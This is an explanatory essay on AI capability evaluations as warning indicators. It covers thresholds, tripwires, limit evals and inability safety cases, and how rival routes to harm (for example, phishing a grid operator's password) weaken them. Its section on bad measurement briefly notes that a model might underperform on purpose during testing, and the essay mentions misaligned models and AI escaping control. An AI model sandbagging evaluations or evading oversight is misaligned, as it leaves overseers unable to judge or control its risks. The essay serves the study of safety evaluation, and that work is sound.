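# AI Warning Indicators and the Other Routes to the Harm They Warn Of

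## What a warning indicator assumes about how harm happens

An AI warning indicator is a measurement that people track because they expect a change in it to warn of a later harm. It is usually a test score. For example, a developer gives a new model expert virology questions, or programs with planted security flaws, and records how many the model gets right. The ability being tested is called the monitored capability. The developer sets an alarm threshold in advance, and a score below it is called a silent reading, while a score above it is called an alarm. After an alarm, the developer adds safeguards, holds back the release or stops training, depending on what it has promised to do.

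The harms in question are an engineered epidemic, a cyberattack that takes down a power grid, and an AI system that escapes human control. No test measures any of these directly. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use "key risk indicators" to mean measurements of an AI system's behaviour that can serve as indirect evidence about a risk. They list benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), red-teaming (experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system), uplift studies (people attempt a task with and without AI help) and incident reports. They built their own method on benchmarks, which are inexpensive to run on any model, and set incident reports aside as too scarce to support much analysis. Because the evidence is indirect, anyone who infers a risk of harm from a score is making a claim about causes.

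### Why the causal claim carries the weight

Engineers who model flood risk can compare their estimates with flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, contrasts this with AI, where no comparable record exists. The catastrophes have not happened, and the near misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented. Nobody can show that a risk model is valid without outcomes to test it on, and the model's purpose is to help people avoid those outcomes.

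Smaller incidents are of limited help in predicting larger harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that future incidents need not resemble those on record, just as past performance in financial markets may be a poor guide to future returns. The absence of incidents is still some evidence, and Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on that risk. But the bound applies to those years, and the worry is about models that did not exist then.

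*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adopts the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early on an emerging risk, when measures may turn out useless, and waiting for clear evidence, when they may come too late. It recommends structured analysis in advance, including threat modelling. Where data are missing, analysts rely on specialists' judgement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how they ask experts for the probability of each step in a scenario, under formal protocols meant to limit the experts' biases.

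An indicator's value depends on its threat model, the written account of who or what could cause a harm and by which steps. At least one developer tracks a capability only if it meets this condition: "It must be possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this rule in a review of developers' safety policies, and criticises the practice of finishing the risk modelling only after deciding what to track. That order is a weakness because an analyst who already has the indicator will find it easy to describe the pathway that runs through it, and has little reason to look for others.

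Medicine has long used the same kind of inference. A drug trial that counted deaths could take many years, so researchers often measure something quicker, a "surrogate endpoint", and infer the effect on deaths. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* gives the example of blood pressure, which stands in for death from heart disease. The inference sometimes fails. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* describes a trial of the drug everolimus in advanced breast cancer. Progression-free survival, the time patients live before their disease gets worse, improved by 6.5 months, but the trial did not show a gain in overall survival. The researchers learned this by going on to measure survival itself, whereas there is no such follow-up for an AI catastrophe.

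### Two chains to the same blackout

Suppose the harm is a blackout across a whole region. An analyst writes down a chain with three links:

- Capability: a model can find unknown flaws in software.
- Use: a criminal group has the model find a flaw in a grid operator's control software, and breaks in.
- Harm: the group shuts down the grid.

A route is a sequence of causes that ends in the harm. If evaluators assume a route in which a group must know of a flaw in a system to get in, they will test models on finding flaws and be reassured by a low score.

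The same blackout can happen through another chain, in which the model is very bad at finding flaws but can write thousands of fluent, personal messages. The group sends them to the operator's staff, one engineer gives away a password, the group logs in, and the same region loses power. This is a rival route, meaning one that ends in the same harm without using the monitored capability. The flaw-finding test could correctly return a score of zero on the morning of the blackout.

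Changing the attacker can have the same effect as changing the method. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) at the security firm Pattern Labs consider a software developer who turns against the power plant or similar site where they work. The developer is already inside, so skill at researching the target from outside hardly matters. The researchers would instead test the ability to move from one machine to the next within the network. They add that most threat models require several capabilities or have "multiple paths that might lead to harm".

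### Three ways a silent reading can mislead

*The measurement is bad.* The model has the capability, but the test misses it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that evaluators who do not draw out a model's full abilities will get false negatives, and that a model might also underperform on purpose. If evaluators leave internet access on, the model may look up a known flaw, and the score will overstate its skill at research. Switching access off makes the test unlike the real case, as Gekker and colleagues observe, because attackers are normally online. Scores are also noisy. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) collects cases where wrong answer keys, exposure to the questions during training or a change of wording shifted results. The "construct validity" in its title is the degree to which a test measures the ability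 it claims to measure.

*The link is false.* The test measures the capability accurately, but the capability does not matter to the harm in the way described in the threat model. For example, breaking into grid equipment may depend mostly on knowledge of obscure industrial hardware and little on skill with the small programs in the test. Barnett and Thiergart state that a failed test is reassuring only if success at the test task is necessary for success at the dangerous one.

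*The harm comes by a rival route.* The test is accurate and the link is real, and the attackers use the stolen password.

Barnett and Thiergart's list of the assumptions behind evaluations of existing models includes each of these: adequate elicitation of abilities, valid test tasks, and threat modelling that covers every relevant threat. They would require developers to state and justify such assumptions. The medical literature divides the problem in much the same way. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* sorts the failures into technical problems with the measurement and a weak causal link. A figure in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), adapted from a 1996 article by Fleming and DeMets, includes the remaining case, in which a disease has several causal pathways and the treatment acts only on the one that runs through the surrogate.

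A false link can be hard to tell from a rival route. Barnett and Thiergart discuss an "unanticipated alternative path" under the heading of valid test tasks, and whether the stolen password belongs there depends on how broadly one describes the dangerous task. If the task is "get into the network", finding flaws was never necessary and the link was false, but if it is "get in through a software flaw", the password is a rival route. A workable rule is to imagine that the test is perfect and the capability does exactly what the threat model describes. If the harm can still happen, there is a rival route. The distinction matters because better testing fixes bad measurement and a better choice of test fixes a false link, but neither addresses a rival route such as the stolen password.

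### The arithmetic of a silent reading

Let *R* be the total risk of the harm over some period, and *w* the share of it that runs through the monitored capability. The risk then has two parts, *wR* through the capability and (1 − *w*)*R* by rival routes. Let a silent reading cut the first part by a fraction *s*, and leave the second part alone for now. What remains is

*w*(1 − *s*)*R* + (1 − *w*)*R* = (1 − *w*·*s*)*R*.

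Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total risk is 5% and the test is good (*s* = 0.9). If four fifths of the risk runs through the capability (*w* = 0.8), a silent reading lowers the risk to 5% × (1 − 0.72) = 1.4%. If only one fifth does (*w* = 0.2), the same score from the same test on the same model lowers it to 5% × (1 − 0.18) = 4.1%.

| Share of risk through the monitored capability (*w*) | Risk left after silence, good test (*s* = 0.9) | Risk left after silence, perfect test (*s* = 1) |
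|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.75% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 4.1% | 4.0% |

*Invented figures; total risk before the test is 5%.*

Bad measurement lowers *s*, and so does a link weaker than the analyst believed. Rival routes lower *w*. Even a perfect test leaves (1 − *w*) of the risk standing, so when *w* is 0.2 the whole effort of getting from a good test to a perfect one buys a tenth of a percentage point. (Adding the two parts treats the routes as if only one of them could ever succeed. For risks of a few per cent the error is tiny: independent risks of 4% and 1% combine to 4.96%.)

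Murray and colleagues come closest to offering a procedure for estimating *w*. They split a field of risk into scenarios, and for each one they multiply how often someone starts the sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to its end, and how much damage results. In principle, one could add up all the scenarios and calculate what share of the total needs the monitored capability. But participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suspected that many current methods yield only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a fraction of what could happen. If the missing scenarios are mostly routes that don't need the monitored capability, which seems likely when analysts start from the capability they already test, then the total will be too low, making *w* too high and a silent reading look more reassuring than it is.

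### Rival routes weaken alarms too

If the flaw-finding model instead crosses its threshold, the added risk depends on what attackers could already do. For example, a group might have a 30% chance of causing the blackout by stealing passwords, and the new capability might give it a separate 40% chance. If the two attempts are independent, the group's chance of causing the blackout is now 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 58%, so the capability has added 28 percentage points, not 40. If stealing passwords alone had given the group a 90% chance, the capability would have added only 4 points.

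Careful definitions allow for other routes to the same harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, places a capability threshold where access to the model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm "relative to existing tools". Murray and colleagues first estimate a baseline risk with little or no use of AI, then ask how much risk the AI adds, which they call marginal risk. This is the right comparison for most misuse, but it requires an estimate of the risk from other routes, which testing the model doesn't provide.

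The discount should not be too large, because some people had no other way to cause the harm, and for them the new capability counts in full. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately from each attacker's chance of success, partly because an AI system may do little for a skilled group and still bring in many unskilled ones.

### Routes that rise and fall together

The discussion so far has left out that an indicator that has not been triggered can also be evidence against the other routes to harm, if the routes share a cause. A model that is weak at finding software flaws is often weak in general, so it may also write poor deceptive messages. A low score on the flaw-finding test is then indirect evidence about the messages. Jackson and colleagues say that AI capabilities "tend to move in tandem", and give the example of a model that is good at creating malware and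 therefore probably good at evading detection.

The formula needs another term if silence also cuts the rival part of the risk by a fraction *r*. The remaining risk is then 1 − *w*·*s* − (1 − *w*)·*r* of the original. In the unfavourable case above, with *w* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.9, even a modest *r* of 0.3 lowers the risk from 4.1% to 2.9%.

The size of *r* is partly an empirical question. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks from different fields as between benchmarks from the same field. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a statistical method for summarising a table of scores in as few dimensions as possible, and found one dominant dimension, "general capability",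 which accounted for about half of the variation.

These figures are weaker support than they look. Epoch AI itself warns that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, so part of the correlation only reflects that newer models are better than older ones. Kearns found that the dominant factor standard methods extract from scores on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, appears to be largely a stand-in for model size. When he modelled size separately, that factor disappeared and his estimates predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better. If capabilities are correlated because of size, the correlation might not hold for a small model trained intensively for one purpose.

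Epoch AI's post also gives two possible explanations for the dominant dimension. One deep ability may improve performance on everything, or the abilities may be unrelated and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same either way, but the difference matters for a warning indicator because, in the second case, a developer can invest in one ability and raise it without raising the others. The post finds a little evidence for this in a smaller, second dimension, on which several of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024 and 2025 scored highest. These models were strong at operating computers and carrying out office tasks but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, so their mathematics scores would have been a poor warning indicator for autonomous computer use.

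A shared cause can also make a warning come too late. Developers often test for a precursor, an ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, so that they have time to react. If both abilities come from "an underlying third factor", as Barnett and Thiergart put it, they may appear together, leaving developers with no advance warning. *r* should be close to zero for any route that does not depend on models becoming more capable, such as wider use of existing systems.

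### Attackers who change route

Measuring a capability doesn't change the behavior of people who intend harm, but the safeguards that follow an alarm may, because people who find one route closed can try another. With a 5% risk and *w* = 0.8, as before, 4 percentage points run through the monitored capability and 1 point does not. If the developer blocks nine tenths of the monitored route, that removes 3.6 points, leaving a total risk of 1.4% if nobody switches. If half of the blocked risk reappears on the rival route, that route grows from 1 point to 2.8 and the total is 3.2%. The safeguard has still reduced the total risk, but *w*, the monitored capability's share of it, has dropped from 0.8 to about 0.13. The next silent reading will therefore be much weaker evidence that the total risk is low.

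Airport security provides some evidence about such switching. US airports introduced metal detectors and closer passenger screening in the early 1970s. According to CrimeSolutions, a database of the US National Institute of Justice, a review of five studies found that hijackings fell by about 6 per unit of time, while other attacks, such as bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking, rose by about 6.8. The review found no significant effect on attacks overall. An official who watched only hijackings would have reported a clear success. However, four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, and none covers the measures that airports adopted after 2001.

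Displacement does not always happen. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015), which concerns the same metal detectors, cites a long line of crime research in which displacement is "far from inevitable" and often depends on the particulars of the offence. After a prevention measure, crime often falls even in places the measure did not target. For AI misuse, the particulars would include how much skill the other route requires and whether the attackers know about it. The blackout group could probably switch from flaws to passwords within a week, while a lone amateur who needed a chatbot's help with every step might give up. Displacement does not apply to accidents, because nobody chooses the route.

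An estimate of *w* therefore goes out of date. Jackson and colleagues say the same of risk models in general, because most describe one likely attack against one assumed defence, while attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month. Modellers can include this adaptation in the model, which adds many more uncertain numbers, or they can redo the estimate often. The workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up with the changes.

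## The case for watching one bottleneck capability

A developer that cannot keep a full risk model up to date can still watch one step in it. The ideal step is a bottleneck, which every plausible route to the harm must pass through. Suppose nobody can make a dangerous pathogen without expert guidance, and most people who want to make one lack that guidance. The developer needs to find out whether its new AI model can provide it. As long as the model can't, its other abilities don't matter for this harm, and the share *w* in the arithmetic above is close to 1.

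Few people who hold this position claim to have found a perfect bottleneck. Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to measure whatever would make a critical difference to an attacker, which may be a bottleneck, the hardest part of the work, or a skill that lets a few people attack on a large scale. They think evaluators often can't list every threat model beforehand, and would start with the main ones and refine them.

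### From a threat model to a promised response

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the procedure. Researchers first identify who might misuse a model, what those people want, and what the model would add to the tools they already have. From this they work out the most plausible pathways to severe harm and the expected damage. They then pick the abilities that would raise the risk most and set a capability threshold for each.

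Such a threshold is often too abstract to test directly. If it concerns helping an amateur build a bioweapon, for example, someone has to decide how much help and which weapons count, and no evaluator can let an amateur try. Evaluators use proxy tasks instead. They ask the model multiple-choice questions about synthesising a pathogen, have experts grade its longer answers, give it software tools and a practical job, or run uplift studies.

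Evaluators also have to try hard to make the model succeed, since attackers will. The Google DeepMind researchers cite work in which tool use, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised scores on a set of security tasks by up to 20 times. They leave open how much effort is enough. Because nobody can run the tests constantly, developers set the alarm below the threshold and measure the margin in months or training compute. After an alarm, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor users, restrict access, and tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

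Gekker and colleagues give the example of a software developer who turns against a power plant. They suggest that a model reaches the threshold when it writes code that can spread from machine to machine inside the network and that standard security products will probably not detect. They want experts to agree on a definition like this while designing the test, because disagreement then does far less damage than disagreement over the results.

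### Tripwires and limit evals

By the end of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies with capability thresholds, but Karnofsky observed in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) that they had not explained how they chose them. He calls the threshold ability a tripwire. It triggers a commitment of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place", and the developer delays its work if they are not. Karnofsky gave reasons for choosing one X over another, though he did not invent these commitments. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

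A tripwire should belong to a plausible threat model, and the ability should be one that might emerge fairly soon. The safeguards should be difficult enough to need preparation, because a developer can add easy ones whenever a risk appears. The damage should be very large, which for Karnofsky means a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion or a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion. Finally, the description has to be specific enough for someone to design a test from it. He proposes six candidates:

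- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state to build far worse ones
- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for the effect it has
- automating AI research or greatly accelerating it

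Most tests in 2024 were much easier than anything a terrorist would have to do. Evaluators could tell that a model was far from dangerous if it failed an easy quiz, but they learned little if it passed. Karnofsky therefore paired each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test of the ability that anyone could run within a year or so. For biological weapons, people without deep expertise would work in a laboratory on a safe pathogen that poses similar difficulties to a dangerous one, some with the model's help and some without. He cited the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent for tests at the level of a state programme. In that experiment, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. For cyberattacks, experts would try to break into organisations that had agreed to take part.

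Limit evals are expensive, so Karnofsky also wants to use them as a guide to cheaper tests. If a task is a prerequisite for the limit eval, a model that fails the task would presumably fail the limit eval too. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in practice, but evaluators would have no harder test left to show this. He therefore wants the developer to assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

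Limit evals can also catch some rival routes, because evaluators can set a goal and let participants choose the method. In the blackout example, a flaw-finding test would miss the stolen password, but experts asked to get into a grid operator's network may well try stealing one. The tripwire's definition can still exclude some routes. For example, Karnofsky's tripwire for state cyber operations covers only what attackers can do remotely and leaves out recruiting insiders, such as a bribed engineer.

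### The inability argument

If a model stays below the threshold, the developer can argue that it is safe because it is not able to do the harm. Google DeepMind's researchers call this an inability safety case. The argument has four premises:

1. The harm requires capability X. **(A rival route makes this premise false.)**
2. A system with X would succeed at the test tasks.
3. Evaluators drew out as much of the system's ability as an attacker could.
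4. The system failed the test tasks.

It follows that the system lacks X and cannot cause the harm. People often shorten the argument to "a system that cannot do X cannot cause harm that requires X". This is true by definition, but it does not establish whether a particular harm requires X. Testing the system further cannot settle that question, because the answer depends on facts about laboratories, power grids and criminals.

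Google DeepMind makes this claim when it writes that the proxy tasks should correlate closely with capabilities "necessary" for causing severe harm. But the threat modelling behind those tasks looks for the most plausible pathways to harm, and a capability can be essential to every pathway on that list without being essential to the harm itself. The procedure therefore supports a high *w*, while the strict form of the inability argument needs *w* to be 1.

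At least one developer states this premise openly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) on eight claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient". Critics can therefore attack that claim directly, but it is still hard to show that a list of routes is complete.

The argument also assumes that attackers can't get the bottleneck capability elsewhere. A group with its own virologist doesn't need a model that replaces one, and might use a weaker model for something else. This is why carefully written thresholds specify who the model would help. The claim that harm requires expert guidance from the model is believable for an amateur working alone, but much less so for a team of professionals.

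### Thresholds and determinations in 2026

Anthropic has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had likely reached CB-1.

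CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic (2026) revised it in May "to better track the threat model of concern". The old wording covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the new wording requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it could matter for rival routes. A model that greatly helped a team without replacing its top specialists could have counted under the old wording but might not count now.

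A model can meet each cyber threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in two ways. It reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches Critical if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. In announcing the framework, OpenAI explained that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones.

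OpenAI promised to put safeguards in place before releasing a model at High, and to halt further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. The second promise became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then presented preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. In September, *Path to Astra* classified Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level, and OpenAI began a limited release within days.

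The tests gave a warning before release, as they should, but OpenAI was less ready to respond. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research differs because no single test of a model can show whether it has been crossed. It is crossed when AI has doubled the overall pace at which AI capabilities improve. In February, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed an older research threshold was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR, a non-profit outside evaluator, then studied Anthropic's mid-July models with access to unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's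 Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the company based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier it had written that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

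A threshold on the pace of progress covers every route to faster progress, since any mix of models, tools and researchers that doubles the pace will cross it. But clear evidence arrives only after the pace has changed, unless the developer relies on a forecast, as Anthropic did. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes what it labels a leading indicator (a research agent better than any human scientist) and a lagging one (a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months). Developers who want early warning have to measure an ability and then argue that the harm depends on it.

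### How well the reasons hold up

The best reason to watch one bottleneck capability is that it can be measured early. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into practice systems to find hidden text. That November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI then planned as though each new model could reach its "High" level for cybersecurity. Waiting for incidents would have left less time to prepare, though a rise of 49 points in three months still leaves little.

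Supporters also value a clear trigger. Safeguards are expensive and get in the way of legitimate uses, so Google DeepMind's researchers want to apply them when the risk justifies them, and a threshold agreed in advance gives a developer less room for excuses. Events in 2026 only partly support this argument. Developers revised definitions and responses as their models approached the thresholds, and a clear trigger does not guarantee a firm response. In February, Anthropic said it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic later stated explicitly that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

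Because many routes need a generally capable model, one well-chosen indicator may give information about several of them. Karnofsky deliberately left some abilities off his list because another tripwire seemed a good early sign of them. He expects AI research to be automated before research in other fields, since developers work hardest on it and it needs little physical presence. If he is right, then as long as the tripwire for AI research has not been triggered, that is evidence that AI cannot yet automate robotics or surveillance research either. This is the shared cause that the previous section represented by the fraction *r*.

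Critics object that attackers will combine a model with other tools. Supporters reply that good thresholds already allow for this. If a threshold concerns what an amateur can achieve with the model's help, the measurement includes the amateur's search engine, software and laboratory equipment. OpenAI's Critical cyber level refers explicitly to a "tool-augmented model", and the company tests with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). The reply is right about definitions, but in practice evaluators test only the combinations they have thought of, and OpenAI treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use.

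### What its holders concede

Karnofsky says his list is not exhaustive. It leaves out specialised tools, such as software for designing biological molecules, and he lists a formal mapping of all plausible threats as future work. He also grants that no AI risk depends only on AI. Tighter control of DNA synthesis, for example, could reduce the danger from a model that has crossed the biological tripwire.

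New abilities can open routes to harm that nobody considered when setting the thresholds. Anthropic says language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy in 2023. They can now browse the web, run code and act in many steps, and the company says each new ability brought new risks.

Developers deliberately leave some harms out of this method. Google DeepMind's researchers set aside "structural" risks, which arise from many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault. They count a gradual loss of human control among these risks. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. It dropped persuasion from its framework, partly because it thinks many of the problems need society-wide solutions, while Karnofsky kept persuasion as a tripwire.

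For a given harm, the position fails if people can cause the harm about as easily with a model below the threshold as with one above it. In the biological case, a limit eval could test this by giving amateurs a model that failed the proxy tasks and letting them use any other tools they like. If they complete the safe stand-in for the whole job nearly as often as amateurs with a stronger model, the monitored capability was not the bottleneck. One success by a rare and difficult route would be much weaker evidence. It would lower *w* a little, but the threshold would still be useful. A developer that stops testing once a model fails the proxy tasks will miss both results, so it has reason to run an occasional limit eval on models it believes are safe.

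## The case for judging the model together with its tools and users

A limit eval that lets amateurs use any tools they like measures more than the model, and some researchers think all safety tests should. They think danger depends on the whole system, which consists of the model, the software and equipment connected to it, and the people who use it. A test of what the model knows on its own can miss the danger when another part of the system supplies what the model lacks.

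Suppose the group that wants to black out a region has a 2% chance of success on its own (the figures here are invented). A model that can plan an attack but can't find software flaws would leave the chance at 2%, and so would a flaw-finding program that no one in the group could operate. But if the group had both, and the model could operate the program, the chance might be 30%. The model's developer and the program's maker could each test their own product alone and correctly find that it adds nothing. The inability argument fails here because the program supplies the flaw-finding skill that the harm requires and the model lacks.

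### How a system gains abilities that its model lacks

A language model that makes mistakes in arithmetic can get the right answer from a calculator. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) review such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. One example is Toolformer, a small language model that other researchers trained to call a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. Toolformer had to learn when to send a sum to the calculator and what to do with the result, but it didn't have to get better at arithmetic itself. A more worrying application connects a model to laboratory robots that synthesise chemicals.

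The tool may itself be a single-purpose AI model. Toolformer can pass a foreign phrase to a separate translation system and use the English it returns, so testing Toolformer alone on foreign vocabulary would underestimate what the two systems can do together. A general model might use software for designing biological molecules in the same way.

Models can also divide a task between them. For example, one model can write 100 solutions to a maths problem while another, trained as a checker, scores them and submits the best. The pair can solve problems that the first model usually gets wrong, as long as one solution is right and the checker picks it.

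The software around a model can improve after release while the model stays the same. Parsel, for example, is a program that breaks a coding job into short descriptions of what each part should do, has a model write the parts, and searches for a combination that passes the tests. Sometimes a better prompt is enough to improve results. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps made it significantly better.

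Finally, the users may already have most of what they need. A baker with a shop, suppliers and twenty years of experience may need only translated labels to start selling abroad, while the same translation is useless to somebody without a bakery.

Adding a tool is usually far cheaper than training a better model. Davidson and colleagues measure the benefit as a "compute-equivalent gain", which is 5 if a model with the tool performs as well as one without it that was trained with five times as much computing power. Most of the techniques they reviewed had gains above 5 on at least one benchmark, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original. The individual numbers are rough, because they come from other researchers' papers, and those researchers may have picked benchmarks that favored their own technique. The difference in cost is still large enough to matter for warning,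 because a great many people can add a tool to a frontier model that few companies could afford to train.

### Ingredients and ladders

Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, describe extreme harm as requiring a set of ingredients. In their diagram, an attack requires capabilities 1 and 2, and either 3 or 4. The model can supply each of these, but so can the user, a hired worker or another AI system. Shevlane (2023) writes in *An early warning system for novel AI risks* that "The AI system doesn't need to provide all the ingredients". The attack also requires the will to use the capabilities for harm, which comes from a malicious user, a misaligned model, or both.

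The argument is easy to write down. Let *N* be the set of capabilities that an attack needs, and let *M*, *T* and *U* be the sets that the model, its tools and its users bring. The attack is feasible when

*N* ⊆ *M* ∪ *T* ∪ *U*.

A test of the model alone can show that it lacks a capability needed for one method of attack. This rules out the attack only if the model's tools and users lack that capability too. Even then, the model and its users may be able to cause the harm without it, because one capability can sometimes replace another.

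The formula slightly understates the difficulty for attackers, because a tool adds nothing unless someone or something in the system can operate it. Davidson and colleagues report that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. A more capable model can therefore make use of old tools that were useless to its predecessor. Shevlane and colleagues left internet browsing and other generally useful abilities off their list of dangerous capabilities, though they acknowledged that these might be relevant. A developer that took its indicators from that list would not be tracking the skills a model needs to operate its tools.

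They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or bad goals. By their own argument, a developer shouldn't rule out that danger when a model's capabilities are insufficient, because a user might have the one ingredient the model lacks.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, which Carter Musheno wrote in 2026 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts more weight on who the user is. Musheno pictures each harm as a gate at the top of a ladder. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is for a particular actor to achieve, regardless of how bad it would be. The rungs are things such as expertise, money, materials, equipment, staff and access. Nearly every actor already has some rungs, and AI can add some of the missing ones. Suppose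 the gate is ten rungs up and a model adds two. A state laboratory that already has eight will reach the gate, while an amateur with one will still be seven short.

Judging the whole system can lower an estimate of risk as well as raise it. For example, Musheno notes that a model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't provide centrifuges, and one that writes propaganda doesn't provide an audience that trusts the source. He wants evaluators to name the actor and what the actor already has, identify the obstacle that the model weakens, and record which physical and human obstacles remain. They would then compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without the model.

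Unlike the list of ingredients, the ladder shows only one route, so it cannot represent the choice between capability 3 and capability 4. An analyst could carefully track each step on the flaw-finding ladder and still miss a group that is using a stolen password instead. A separate ladder for each route would fix this, but someone would have to know the routes.

### "AI safety is not a model property"

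In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) draw a more radical conclusion. They argue that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe makes no sense without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing emails. Such an email may tell an employee that a deadline is near and ask them to open an attachment. The text could be an ordinary work email. Only the attachment is malicious, and the attacker never shows it to the model. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails.

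They find the same pattern in other cases, where the user supplies what makes the result harmful. A would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask about synthetic biology in general, and a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

The argument is convincing about refusals, its main target. It is less damaging to warning indicators, because testers can measure how persuasive a model's emails are without knowing what anyone will attach to them. Narayanan and Kapoor want red-teaming to continue as an early warning. They would drop the question of whether people can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes, and ask what attackers can now achieve with the best models available. For example, red-teamers could test whether a system built on such a model can automate a whole attack, from researching the victim on social media to sending the email,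 taking over the account, stealing data and covering the tracks.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they say their reasoning applies less strongly to accidents and some other failures. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so training a model to refuse is the right response. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say outright that aligning models is not useless.

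They have kept to this position since. Their newsletter's index, *At a glance*, still lists the essay as foundational, and TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* quotes a later article: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed ..." In May 2026 they applied the position to government policy in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which objects to any strategy that depends on keeping capable models out of the wrong hands, because such a strategy "relies on a single chokepoint". They would rather spread defences over the later steps of an attack, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws. These measures work against attackers who use a different model, or none.

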